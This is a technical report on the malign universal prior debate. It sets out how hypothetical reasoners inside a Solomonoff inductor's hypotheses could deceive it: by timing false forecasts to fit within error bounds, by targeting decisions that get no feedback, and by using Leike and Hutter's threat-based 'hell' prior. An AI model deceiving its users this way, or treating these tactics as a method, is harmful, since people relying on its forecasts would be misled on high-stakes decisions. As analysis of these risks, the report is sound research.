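An inductor that uses the universal prior compares the lengths of programs that print its string of bits. It doesn't have to choose a moment or decide whether its records are reliable. A fluctuation hypothesis can compete only if a short program can locate the string somewhere in random noise. The following calculation is this report's own derivation from the rules for pointers, not a result from the cosmologists.

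A given record of n bits matches a random stretch of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so it first turns up after about 2^n tries. Writing down a number of that size takes about n bits. A ten-bit record, for example, turns up after about 1,024 tries, and it takes about ten bits to say which try it was. Pointing to the record in noise is therefore no shorter than writing it out. (The pointer also needs a few bits to mark where it ends.)

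A record might happen to have an unusually short address, but the chance of saving more than 20 bits this way is less than one in a million. Fewer than 2^(n−20) addresses are shorter than n − 20 bits, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of leading to the record.

Endless noise contains every finite record infinitely often, but the extra copies don't increase the record's total weight. If the contents of the noise are independent of the addresses, the pointers to a given n-bit record have on average 2^(−n) of the weight of all pointers, so all copies of the record together have about 2^(−n) of the weight of their world. SIA gives such a different answer because it would count every copy in full.

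The source of the noise also makes no difference. A short program can imitate randomness, for instance by printing the digits of π, and then the pointer takes n bits. A program that instead reads random bits from its own input also needs n bits, because n of those input bits have to be right.

Raw coordinates would be far worse for a physical Boltzmann brain. Since brains appear at a rate of about e^(−10^66), it would take more than 10^66 bits to say where and when to find one, while a lifetime of human experience contains only about 10^16 bits. A program could save most of these coordinate bits by searching for brains and skipping the empty space, but it would still have to specify which brain. If it searched for a brain whose memories fit our laws of physics, it would have to contain those laws, and a program that ran them directly could do the same job without the noise.

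A fluctuation hypothesis treats the data as coin tosses and adds an account of brains, whereas ordinary physics compresses the record. Suppose the laws take 160,000 bits, as in Hutter's larger estimate, and the pointer to a camera takes 400. Suppose also that physics predicts 70 percent of what the camera records, so that each recorded bit adds 0.3 bits to the total. The noise hypothesis then gives the shorter total description for about the first 229,000 recorded bits. After a million, its description is about 540,000 bits longer, and its odds against physics are about 1 to 2^540,000.

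Each further lawful observation weakens the noise hypothesis relative to the intended one. If physics predicts the next 100 bits with near certainty, the intended hypothesis keeps nearly all its weight when they arrive. The noise hypothesis loses a factor of 2^100, because its pointer must now specify the location of a record that is 100 bits longer.

### What Müller says about the next observation

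Müller reaches a similar conclusion from his theory that an observer is a pattern of data and that universal induction sets the chances of what the observer sees next. In McQueen and Müller (2026), *Realism about the external world*, he defends this theory against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in an external world. Müller compares asking whether you are the Boltzmann brain or the ordinary one to asking whether the number five is the fingers of your left hand or of your right. You can instead ask whether your next observations will be ordinary or the chaos that a Boltzmann brain would see.

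An ordinary brain's surroundings are closely related to what the brain already contains, so its next observations are easy to compute from its past ones. A Boltzmann brain's surroundings are unrelated to its contents, so the shortest way to describe what it sees next is to list it, with "no compression at all". Müller concludes that ordinary observations are far more likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

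This is the same penalty for further observations as in the calculation above, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself. There are 2^100 ways for the next 100 bits to be chaotic. Each is very unlikely, but together they would be likely if the noise hypothesis still had most of the weight. It doesn't, because the lawful record so far has reduced its weight too much. McQueen and Müller present their version as an intuition and leave the technical argument to Müller's earlier work.

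Some chance of chaos remains, because a program can follow the laws of physics up to the present and print noise afterward, with extra bits needed only for the moment of the change and the instruction to change. *Algorithmic Idealism* gives the simplest example of such a break. After n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is about 1/n for most values of n. The chance of such a break comes from short descriptions of a change in the rules, and the number of Boltzmann brains doesn't affect it.

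McQueen objects that a Boltzmann brain's state might contain signs of its surroundings that the brain isn't aware of. In an earlier example of Müller's, an insect's nervous system registers the edge of a table before the insect notices it, so a fall is predictable from the insect's state. Perhaps the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain register the heat around it, so its disintegration is just as predictable. Müller answers that nearly all such brains would be in surroundings close to maximum entropy, and that at maximum entropy the parts of a system carry no information about each other. He accepts that his theory needs a fuller account of how agents should reason when they know only part of their own state. An inductor doesn't have this difficulty, because it conditions on its whole record.

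A harder objection is that in the long-lived universe, nearly every brain that did this calculation would be wrong. This is still true under the universal prior, which gives those brains little weight because locating them takes a long description. Someone who thinks every observer counts equally has no reason to accept that weighting.

### A record in an easy place

Noise contains the right record only at places that are hard to describe, whereas manipulators choose an easily described place and write the record there. The table uses the same camera as before. In it, the manipulators have a ten-bit advantage over the intended hypothesis, as in the earlier example, where selection saved them 50 bits and their world and channel added 40.

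| Length of the record | Fluctuation | Intended hypothesis | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 163,400 | 163,390 |
| 1 million bits | 1,000,000 | 460,400 | 460,390 |
| 100 million bits | 100,000,000 | 30,160,400 | 30,160,390 |

More data eliminates the fluctuation hypothesis, but the manipulators keep their ten-bit lead as long as they copy accurately. Their output channel stays the same however long the record gets, and the camera's random noise adds as many bits to their hypothesis as to the intended one.

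Manipulators also do better than the program that switches from physics to noise, because that program has to specify the moment of the change, while manipulators choose it themselves.

The cosmologists' remedies for Boltzmann brains don't help here either. If empty space decayed soon enough, our universe would produce no Boltzmann brains. But Adversaria, the simple world whose inhabitants want to influence the inductor, would still have a short program, and its weight doesn't depend on what happens to empty space in our universe.

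### Is belief in manipulators unstable too?

An AI might conclude from the physics it observes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers want to influence it. If it is right, the makers supplied the physics it reasoned from. Birch raises the same objection to Bostrom, and Carroll has a similar worry about Boltzmann brains.

But the AI is in a better position than a Boltzmann brain, because its reasoning works and its records are orderly for a reason. If the makers copied a real world accurately, what the AI has learned about physics is true of that world, and the only doubtful step is the inference from that world to the one outside. An AI that reached the same conclusion by studying which simple programs could contain civilizations would depend even less on its sensors, since false camera images don't make a mathematical argument invalid. Cognitive instability therefore weakens the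 AI's belief in manipulators to the extent that the belief rests on observed physics.

An inductor that uses a fixed mixture of programs doesn't infer manipulators from its observations, because the program for Adversaria has its weight before the first bit arrives. This resembles the version of Elga's story in which you know before you read the label that only Labelscramble could make you see those words, so distrusting the label doesn't undermine that knowledge.

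Carroll would give unstable hypotheses a prior of zero. The universal prior weights every program by its length alone, whether or not an inductor could justifiably believe what the program implies. To apply Carroll's remedy, somebody would have to recognize the manipulators' programs and remove them, which would produce a different prior. A person who finds belief in Adversaria self-undermining may have good reason to ignore the inductor's forecast, but this won't change the forecast.

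## Can the reasoners know what to output?

Manipulators do better than random noise only because they write the correct record in a place where a short program will read it. So they need some idea of where such a program would look, and they need to know what a sensor in another world has recorded. Critics of Christiano's argument have denied that manipulators could know either.

### A tape that nobody inside can read

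A 2021 line-by-line critique of Christiano's argument describes each hypothesis as a machine with several tapes. An input tape supplies random bits. The simulated world and its inhabitants exist on the work tapes, which the machine reads and rewrites as it runs. The machine writes its output on a separate tape that it can never read. Nothing on the output tape can affect the work tapes, so the inhabitants can't find out what is on it by experiment.

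Suppose the inhabitants know their physics perfectly, including that their machine has ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape, with two possible symbols on each tape. The machine can then be in 80 different situations, and in each one it writes a 0 on the output tape, writes a 1, or writes nothing. That makes 3^80 possible sets of output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and these rules are independent of the rules that drive the world. If the inhabitants discover that state 7 organizes everything important in their universe, they still learn nothing about whether the machine writes anything in that state. Every set of output rules also has an equally likely twin with the 0s and 1s swapped, so the critic argued that nothing the inhabitants do can make the next output bit more likely to be a 1.

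The critic conceded that the reasoners have one clue. If somebody is running their program to make predictions and hasn't stopped it yet, its output so far must match a stream of data from a world with computers in it. But this is a reason for them to carry on as they are ("don't rock the boat", in the critic's words), because a deliberate error would get their world switched off.

The clue is also evidence that the output doesn't come from an easily described place. If one conspicuous cell supplied the output, a much simpler machine could probably print the same bits without a whole world around the cell. A world with a lot of weight is therefore more likely to have an output that depends on its complicated features. In that case, a few enthusiasts couldn't just write messages at a special site. They would have to change how their whole society develops, and everyone else would have opinions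 about the change. The best plan the critic could think of was to help ensure that virtue is rewarded at home, in the hope that anyone watching would believe it is rewarded elsewhere.

### Guessing better than a camera

Christiano agreed that the reasoners can't raise the proportion of output strings that begin with a 1. But they are trying to produce a long record x followed by a 1. Suppose they send the string as a series of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. If the channel reads the frequencies the other way round, the program prints the string with every bit flipped. The inductor discards that program at the first bit, so it adds no weight to a 0 after x. Uncertainty about the encoding therefore halves the reasoners' weight but doesn't push the forecast toward 0. It also halves the weight of the intended hypothesis, because for every program that reads the camera correctly,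 another reads it with the 0s and 1s swapped.

The 127 bits don't help with reading a camera's data either. None of the 3^80 sets of rules does this, because it would take many more states. Christiano therefore compared additions to the machine that read a particular camera with additions that read something a civilization can control. Most additions do neither and print garbage, so the reasoners can ignore them.

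Christiano used the Game of Life as an example. If our physics were a Game of Life, a camera's data would be stored on a hard drive as the magnetization of tiny regions, each a vast pattern of cells moving across the grid. A program that reads the data would have to describe the drive's design and follow its motion. An advanced civilization could store the same data as the successive values of a single cell. It could also write near the cells that were live at the start, since more short programs read from there than from any distant region, and it could use many such places at once. Christiano challenged the critic to describe any rule for reading the camera that didn't have a simpler counterpart for reading something a civilization controls.

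Suppose rules that read the channels the reasoners control have 2^(−40) of the weight of all possible additions, and rules that read the camera have 2^(−60). Programs that read the reasoners' channels are then about a million times more likely than programs that read the camera, although any one inhabitant has only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of living in a program that reads those channels. The inhabitants don't need to know which program they live in, because the same physics appears in programs with every possible output rule, and writing on a channel changes the output of every program that reads it.

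The critic also objected that Christiano let the reasoners act at too small a loss. If a civilization makes the attempt with a probability of 1 percent, its programs lose only about 7 bits. The critic compared this to shoes that cost $100, which is more than you want to pay. Buying them with a probability of 1 percent would cost you $1 on average, but it is no better a bargain, because you would have only a 1 percent chance of getting the shoes.

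Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight, so manipulators who are far ahead can give up 7 bits and still control most of the forecast. His answer doesn't apply to manipulators who are behind, and for them the comparison with the shoes is right. If they start with a hundredth of the intended hypothesis's weight, they control about 1 percent of the forecast, and acting 1 percent of the time reduces this to about 0.01 percent.

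Both sides made concessions. The critic accepted that some output rules need fewer additional states than others, and that the inhabitants aren't completely ignorant. If they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in their world, that string becomes more likely to appear in the output, because the output is probably simple to describe given the world. The critic still thought this gave them very little control, while Christiano thought the quantitative comparison was "a blow-out" in the reasoners' favor.

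They also disagreed about the danger of being switched off. In the table of estimates, the critic had allowed 5 bits for the decision to falsify the record, assuming that 31 out of 32 civilizations that try to control their output would do so to survive. Christiano replied that the reasoners are only being imagined, not run, so a wrong bit wouldn't end anything. If the reasoners understand this, most of the 5 bits disappear.

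Christiano has the stronger argument about blindness. The reasoners can't see the output tape from inside their universe, but neither could the camera's builders, who, unlike the reasoners, weren't trying to be easy to find. The objection still justifies a penalty, which might be anywhere from a handful of bits to several dozen.

### Nobody they can simulate uses the prior

The second objection, which nostalgebraist raised in 2024, is that the reasoners can't simulate the worlds they are supposed to copy the record from. In those worlds somebody uses the universal prior, which is uncomputable.

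The prior is still simple. Its definition takes a few lines, and the reasoners could write it down as easily as Solomonoff did. The prior is also *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. The universal prior is equivalent to a weighted mixture of all the lower semicomputable distributions of this kind, so it is one of its own hypotheses. Somebody in a computable world could draw strings from it by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine.

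Predicting with the universal prior is harder than sampling strings from it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that the prior's predictions, its conditional probabilities, are not lower semicomputable. So no program that uses coin tosses can, for every record x, print a next bit with exactly the right probabilities. If one could, we could list the toss sequences that lead to a 1 and add up their probabilities to approach the prediction from below, which would make it lower semicomputable. People in a computable world can therefore sample from the universal prior, but no inductor there can predict with it exactly.

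*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains that the predictions are still *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though the user can't tell when it has. Rescaling the prior so that its predictions add up to one preserves this property, but counting only the programs that print forever destroys it, at least on some reference machines.

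The reasoners might try to wait for the guesses to settle, but the prediction they want depends partly on what their own program prints. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) describes the difficulty of simulating a universe exactly from within it. The simulated universe has to include the computer running the simulation, which has to simulate itself in turn, and so on without end.

The reasoners can predict their own output without simulating themselves because they can decide what it will be, just as a person can decide what to have for lunch without simulating her brain. But the reasoners can't decide what rival civilizations will write. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* counts this among the obstacles for Adversaria. Civilizations in different computable worlds might need to coordinate, and they may find it difficult to reason about each other without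 access to the prior.

### Worlds with an oracle

Steiner suggested a way for the reasoners to get the record without computing any predictions. They look for worlds that are computable except for one object, an *oracle*, which answers questions about the universal prior exactly. They simulate such a world up to the moment before someone first consults the oracle. Everything until then is computable, so the simulation gives them the exact record x. They then write x in their own world, followed by whatever they want the oracle to predict.

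A second question to the oracle is harder to handle, because the record now includes the effects of the first answer. Steiner argued that if the reasoners' programs had most of the weight, they already know that answer because they supplied it. But even with 99.9 percent of the weight, they know the oracle's probability only to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and they would have to guess any further digits that mattered.

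If other programs supplied the answer, the reasoners can continue the simulation separately for each possible answer. Each bit of the answer halves their weight, so a 100-bit answer divides it by 2^100. But a program for the user's real physics can't calculate the oracle's answer either, and has to get the same 100 bits by chance. Both hypotheses lose weight by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change.

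Steiner's suggestion makes the argument work for anyone who owns an oracle but, as he acknowledged, doesn't show that the rest of us are in danger. If nobody in our world ever finds such a device, the reasoners have no reason to be interested in us.

### Approximations run out of time

The reasoners could instead study someone who uses a computable approximation, such as the finite version of the prior that limits program length and running time. Adversaria can influence this user only if its program is allowed enough steps to evolve life, simulate the user's world up to the decision, and write out the record.

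Suppose the user's world has carried out H elementary steps by the time the record is complete. If the reasoners simulate that world in full, their program needs more than H steps. Xu estimates that a world with reasoners and an output channel takes 16 bytes, or 128 bits, before counting the bits that select a target. There are 2^128 strings of that length. A computer in the user's world that ran each of them for H steps would need about 3 × 10^38 times as many steps as that world had carried out. Dividing the computer's time among programs in proportion to their weight gives the same figure, because a 128-bit program gets 2^(−128) of the total.

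The computer is also part of the world that Adversaria has to catch up with. *Is there paradox with infinite space?* refers to results showing that a computer inside a universe cannot process information as fast as the universe does. It concludes from them that simulators must either live in a more sophisticated world than the one they simulate or run the simulation slowly. With an approximation, the user's computer simulates Adversaria, which in turn simulates the user's world, so the innermost copy always lags behind the original. That copy can reach the moment of the decision only if the record stays fixed for an immense time while the computer works.

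The reasoners could save steps by simulating only what affects the record, but they would risk getting some of it wrong. One commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that an Adversaria arising later in the history of the user's own world might look up the record in an archive instead of simulating anything. This could work for the exact prior, but it is useless against an approximation, because the user's computer would have to simulate its own world's future. The archive might also contain the forecast itself, in which case the later civilization would be trying to influence something it could look up.

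A limit on steps also excludes the intended hypothesis. A program that computes our physics from the big bang and then reads a camera needs about H steps too, and by Hutter's estimates the laws alone take at least 16,000 bits. Another commenter pointed out that a time limit will usually exclude our universe, because simulating it is so inefficient. The programs that remain would not be scientific theories in the usual sense. The commenter thought the most likely one is a more efficient learning algorithm that the search found by chance.

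The proposer of the time-limited version was happy with that, since scientists outside particle physics also rely on approximations that are easier to compute. The commenter was less happy, because a learning algorithm found this way might have goals of its own. That danger would differ from Christiano's because it doesn't require another universe or anyone who has guessed an output channel.

Nostalgebraist therefore seems right that practical approximations, which favor fast programs, would give a world like Adversaria little weight. Some researchers have proposed deliberately penalizing slow programs as a remedy. Nostalgebraist's objection is weaker if the user has enough computing power to run whole universes many times over, as Xu assumed some users would.

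### Do approximations approach the same answer?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that if the exact prior is malign, a good enough approximation must be slightly malign, and more so as it improves. A standard defense of Solomonoff's method against the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine is that all versions of the prior almost surely converge as data accumulates. Defenders also answer the objection that the prior is uncomputable by pointing out that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers, because the approximations need not converge with each other.

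The versions of the exact prior converge because none of them rules out anything that another allows. Computable approximations lack this guarantee. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor that gives proper probabilities assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can assign probability zero to different sequences, so that one allows a sequence the other rules out.

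Two predictors can see the same data and never come to agree. For example, one might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin, and so give probability zero to an endless run of 0s, while another is certain that every bit will be a 0. After a million 0s, the first still gives the next 0 a probability of 50 percent, and the second gives it 100 percent. As long as the run continues, they disagree as much as possible about whether it will last forever. Neth cites a more general 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor allows for something that another has ruled out, it must give some probability to the same data driving the two toward maximal disagreement.

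One could accept only approximations that miss the same patterns, but everyone would then rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

What the reasoners learn about the users of one approximation may therefore not hold for the users of another. The result doesn't show that sensible approximations *do* diverge, and it concerns the long run, whereas manipulators care about one decision after a finite record. It also doesn't rule out manipulation, since a record that the reasoners have copied correctly will fit any approximation that includes their program. But it does mean that a claim about the exact prior can't be assumed to hold for the systems that people could build.

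### Predicting without simulating

The system Christiano has in mind only estimates the prior's predictions, and the reasoners could in turn estimate the system's conclusions. Defenders of the argument point out that people routinely make estimates like this. Experts can often predict how a committee will vote without a copy of every member's mind.

A prediction about a committee usually stays nearly right despite a small error, but a small error about the universal prior may produce a qualitatively different result. If an approximation underestimates how long a program would need to run, the manipulators' share of the forecast can fall from nearly all of it to none. An error of 20 bits in either side's description length changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

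Neth also doubts that the system itself can use the exact prior. He considers an agent that adopts this prior as its own and treats computable approximations only as tools for reporting its probabilities. He grants that this would escape his dilemma, but thinks it plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable prior. If so, a system that "uses the universal prior" by reasoning about it is really using its own best guess, and the manipulators matter only if that guess gives them significant weight.

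The guess would have to include what they want. One of Steiner's readers suggested this shouldn't be so difficult, since an AI that expects simple things could work out the most probable behavior of beings in a simple universe, much as people on the forum were already doing. Steiner replied that a simple universe can contain complex creatures, such as us. Even if somebody knew these beings' values, predicting a particular output bit would be very hard without simulating them as they simulate us, because the long-term effects of a string of bits are seldom clear.

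He did think of a possible exception. If somebody built a bomb that could destroy the universe and rigged it to go off when the oracle printed a 1, one might expect the reasoners to print a 0. But he added that they might still be competing with other universes, or might find the explosion funny.

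## Do the inductor's error bounds rule the influence out?

Even reasoners who know exactly what to write are trying to mislead an inductor that learns from its mistakes. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a program generates the data, with or without randomness, the universal prior's total expected error over all time is finite. Every successful manipulation produces an error, so the theorem limits how often manipulators can mislead the inductor, but it doesn't limit how bad the consequences of a single error can be.

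### Why the total is finite

Let μ be a computable source, meaning a program that gives the probability of each next bit, and let K(μ) be its description length. The intended hypothesis is such a source, and it assigns probabilities to whatever the camera records at random.

To compare forecasters, charge each one −log2(p) bits when it gave probability p to the bit that arrives. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. The cost of a whole record x is then −log2 of the probability that the forecaster gave to all of x. The universal prior includes μ with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), and its other hypotheses can only add to the total, so

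M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x).

Taking logarithms gives

cost of M − cost of μ ≤ K(μ).

Sterkenburg gives this two-line proof for mixtures in general. On any record, a mixture's total log loss exceeds each member's by at most −log2 of that member's starting weight. The bound limits only this excess. If the camera records fair coin tosses, even a forecaster who knows μ incurs a loss of one bit per toss.

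Solomonoff stated the theorem in terms of squared errors, where each error is the difference between M's probability for the next bit and the true chance. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) gives the limit on the expected sum of these squares as (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ), apart from a constant. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives twice that figure because it adds the squares for both possible symbols.

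The squared version follows from the first. If the true chance is p, a forecast of q loses on average at least 2(p − q)²/ln 2 bits more than a forecast of p. Someone who keeps giving a fair coin a 60 percent chance of heads loses about 0.029 bits per toss. With a source of 1,000 bits, an inductor could make that mistake at most about 34,000 times.

If the total error over infinitely many predictions is finite, the errors must approach zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the convergence as rapid. For a deterministic source, the inductor assigns the wrong bit a probability below 1/t at prediction t, except at a vanishing fraction of predictions. They add that the totals give no information about the nth prediction. Chernov and colleagues likewise say that the universal prior has no useful guarantee at a particular moment.

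### Fifty errors at a million to one

Suppose manipulators have a 20-bit lead over everything else that fits the record, so the odds in their favor are about a million to one. They write a 1, but the camera shows a 0. The inductor gave the 0 a probability of about one in a million, so it incurs a log loss of 20 bits and discards the manipulators' programs. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the theorem allows 50 such errors. If K(μ) is 160,000 bits, Hutter's larger estimate for the laws of physics, it allows 8,000.

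| Manipulators' lead | Probability given to the correct bit | Cost of the error | Errors allowed if K(μ) is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,025 | 10 bits | about 100 |
| 20 bits | about one in a million | 20 bits | 50 |
| 40 bits | about one in a trillion | 40 bits | 25 |

Fifty errors of this size would need fifty groups of manipulators, each with a million times the combined weight of all the later groups and the intended hypothesis. The first group would then be about 1,000 bits ahead of the intended hypothesis, and nobody in the dispute claims a lead that large. The same proof gives a tighter limit if it starts from the present. If the intended hypothesis now has a share w of the weight, the inductor's extra loss from now on is at most −log2(w) bits. Manipulators who are collectively 20 bits ahead can therefore cause one error at a million to one,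 or twenty errors at even odds, but not both.

That restriction is real, and it would reassure an everyday forecaster. Over a record of 100 million bits, a 20-bit loss averages one five-millionth of a bit per prediction, which no test of average accuracy would detect. But the average matters little if the one error decides how a government spends a fortune.

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* had the same disagreement about a computable version of the prior. One expected the predictor to work well because of the error bound. Another replied that a program with goals of its own can stay well within the bound by carefully timing its false predictions, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules out such programs. The second commenter is right about what the bound permits, because it limits only the total error, whether that comes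 from one large error or many small ones.

Chernov and colleagues tried to do better by using what the inductor has already seen. In their example, a sequence repeats the same 512-by-512 color picture forever. If the picture is random, describing it takes about 6.3 million bits, so the original theorem allows a loss of that size. After seeing the picture once, though, any sensible predictor should expect it again. Their new limit on the extra cost after a record x is, apart from a constant,

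K(μ|x) + K(length of x),

where K(μ|x) is the number of bits needed to describe the source to somebody who already has x. For the repeated picture, this is close to zero after one viewing.

K(μ|x) may not shrink in the same way when x is a long camera record, so it may not be small enough to rule out manipulation, even though the record should contain a great deal of information about our physics. The manipulators have copied the record, so their program fits it too. If their program is shorter than the intended one, "the shortest program that fits this record" describes theirs, and describing the intended one may take additional bits however long the record is.

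### Can enough data remove them?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a review of Xu's post that the malign prior argument overlooks the theorem. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world. A manipulator who wants to keep any weight in the long run must therefore predict as well as possible, and can't sacrifice accuracy to gain influence. So the inductor should be safe to query once it has seen enough data, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

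Christiano replied that manipulators need only some important decisions on which the inductor's users get no feedback, and the ability to recognize those decisions. They can then be accurate everywhere else. He agreed that the problem would not matter much if users got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a bad one.

Feedback matters because the theorem limits the inductor's errors only on bits that it observes. In Matolcsi's story, the oracle predicts that the president will regret a war, so humanity gives up the territory and nobody observes how the president would have felt after the war. When a false forecast is about an option that people reject, the hypothesis that made it loses no weight and can mislead them again at the next decision with the same lead. A 20-bit lead allows one such error if there is feedback, but any number if there is none.

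Wentworth liked this framing but thought that catastrophes were less central than Christiano suggested. In his view, users need to be able to tell which answer is right so that they can train the system on suitable examples before relying on it. If manipulators can recognize a class of decisions for which nobody knows the right answer, nobody can write those examples. The reply was that users must also find the dangerous questions, either by searching for them in advance or by correcting mistakes as they happen, which is too late if the first mistake is fatal.

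More ordinary data doesn't help with this. A billion practice questions would remove the manipulators who lie during practice but leave those who can tell it is practice.

Wentworth's rule would protect someone who queried the inductor at a moment that nobody had reason to single out. If manipulators are 20 bits ahead of the true source, the inductor can assign a probability of 10 percent or less to at most six future observations that the true source gives probability 1, because each such error reduces the manipulators' lead by at least 3.3 bits. Six bad predictions in a million would be a small risk if they fell at random, but the manipulators would choose where they fall.

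### Starting again from an untouched copy

Wyeth and Dai disagreed about whether the manipulators lose influence over time. Wyeth expects them to, because easily described moments for an intervention become rarer, and the hypothesis that simulators will intervene loses weight each time a likely moment passes without one.

A hypothesis containing manipulators may lose weight slowly. Chernov and colleagues use the standard result that describing a whole number n takes at most about 2 × log2(n) bits, plus a constant. That is about 60 bits for a moment around the billionth prediction, and far fewer for exactly the billionth. Manipulators waiting for one particular decision also lose nothing when other moments pass, because they never intended to act then.

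Dai expects simulators to keep their weight by restarting their replicas of the inductor's planet from an untouched copy. The theorem applies to this plan too, and shows its drawback. A replica's weight in the universal prior doesn't depend on when it runs in its own world's history, so replicas that the simulators will build later already have weight now, and they compete with the replicas that are about to depart from real physics.

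Suppose there are ten batches of replicas, each with a trillion times the weight of the real planet, and each batch departs at a different decision. At the first decision, one batch in ten departs, so the inductor assigns the departure a probability of 10 percent. The probability rises to one in nine at the second decision and is close to 1 only at the tenth. If the simulators want even odds at every decision, each batch must weigh as much as all the later ones and the real planet together. With a 40-bit lead, they can get even odds 40 times.

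Restarting therefore lets simulators spread their influence over many decisions without increasing the total. For decisions whose outcomes the inductor observes, Wyeth is right that the fear of simulators eventually fades. But forty important decisions at even odds could be most of the important decisions a civilization ever makes.

### When the world reacts to the forecast

The theorem requires a computable source, and a world containing the exact inductor may not be computable. Suppose the inductor has to predict a lamp that always displays the bit to which the inductor assigns the lower probability. The inductor gives the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so it incurs at least one bit of log loss on every prediction. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no program can compute what the lamp will display without first computing the universal prior's predictions, which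 are uncomputable. Wentworth uses a second copy of the inductor in place of the lamp.

People consult an inductor about important decisions so they can act on its answers, and the results of their actions usually end up in its later data. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore fails in just the cases that interest manipulators. A weaker version holds if the decisions are few. If the inductor's forecasts affect the world only through n yes-or-no choices, a program for the physics with those choices written into it is computable and about n bits longer than the physics alone. The extra loss is then at most about K(μ) + n bits. A 1,000-bit source with 10,000 such choices allows about 11,000 bits of loss, or 550 errors at 20 bits each. The lamp amounts to one choice per prediction, so its bound grows as fast as the record and is useless.

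A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If the inductor predicts a run on a bank and the depositors believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the run. The feedback then confirms that the manipulators who predicted the run were correct, so they keep their weight for later predictions.

Wentworth concluded that manipulators in the prior gain control only under outside conditions such as these, and that a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove the problem. Christiano couldn't see how it would. He expected an identical problem for an inductor designed to handle questions about itself, and he thought that a creature estimating the universal prior by ordinary mathematical reasoning would be vulnerable even in a computable universe. Wentworth is right that the errors must be limited without such conditions, but the 20-bit example supports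 Christiano, since it didn't depend on anyone acting on the forecast.

Christiano added that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. It arises when an inductor is much weaker than the reasoners among its hypotheses, a situation he thinks people should want to avoid for other reasons.

### Good predictions and bad actions

An inductor that also chooses actions has much weaker guarantees. When an inductor only predicts, changing its reference machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors. Jan Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such result can hold for the idealized agent AIXI, because a badly chosen machine can make the agent follow almost any computable policy indefinitely.

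They start with an arbitrary policy, such as "always press the left button", and define an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the environment sends it to "hell", where every later reward is zero. Their new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The new prior still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as universal as the old one.

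Let ε be 0.01, and let rewards be scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1. The agent begins about 99 percent confident in the environment with the hell. While it obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so its confidence never changes. It expects at most 0.0099 from disobeying, so it presses the left button for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, which could be forever.

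The agent's predictions about the left button may be excellent. AIXI provably learns to predict the value of its own policy, but it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes. The false belief about hell produces no prediction error because the agent never tests it.

In one example, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly, but the policy in its prior gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows that policy and does worse than someone tossing a coin. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well, because no threat about the future could influence it.

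A prior like this needn't look very strange. With ε at 0.01, simulating the ordinary machine on the bad one takes only 7 extra bits, so every ordinary hypothesis becomes at most 7 bits longer. Those bits barely affect a bound on prediction errors, but here they determine everything the agent does. The usual test of whether a machine is natural requires each machine to have a short program for simulating the other. If the policy is simple, that test wouldn't reliably exclude the bad machine.

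Leike and Hutter build the threat into the prior themselves, and their environment contains no reasoners. Whether manipulators could get comparable weight on an ordinary machine depends on the disputed comparison of description lengths. If they could, they would keep that weight as long as the agent always obeyed their threat.

An agent could explore and discover that there is no hell. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent that explores enough to eventually overcome a bad prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which is hard to accept if some of the dangers are real.

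### How universal is the guarantee?

All of these results concern a predictor that nobody can run. Sterkenburg argues that the theory doesn't deliver a universal prediction method, which should learn every computable pattern and be something one could carry out. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor meets both conditions. Solomonoff's approach weakens the second condition, requiring only that the method can be approximated from below. The prior meets this weaker condition, but its predictions don't. If one weakens the condition again to include the predictions, a version of Putnam's argument applies at that new level and at every level after it.

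Approximating the prior doesn't give a usable predictor that learns every computable pattern, because anyone who needs a forecast must stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer learns every computable pattern. If no program could make that decision, the method still can't be carried out. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal prior on some reference machine, so the advice to approximate it excludes almost nothing.

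He also doubts that the theorem supports a preference for simplicity. The proof requires only that μ have some weight in the mixture, so it also works for a prior that starts by favoring long programs, as long as every source gets some weight, although the bound for a short source would be weaker. The theorem therefore can't show whether programs with reasoners deserve the weight their length gives them.

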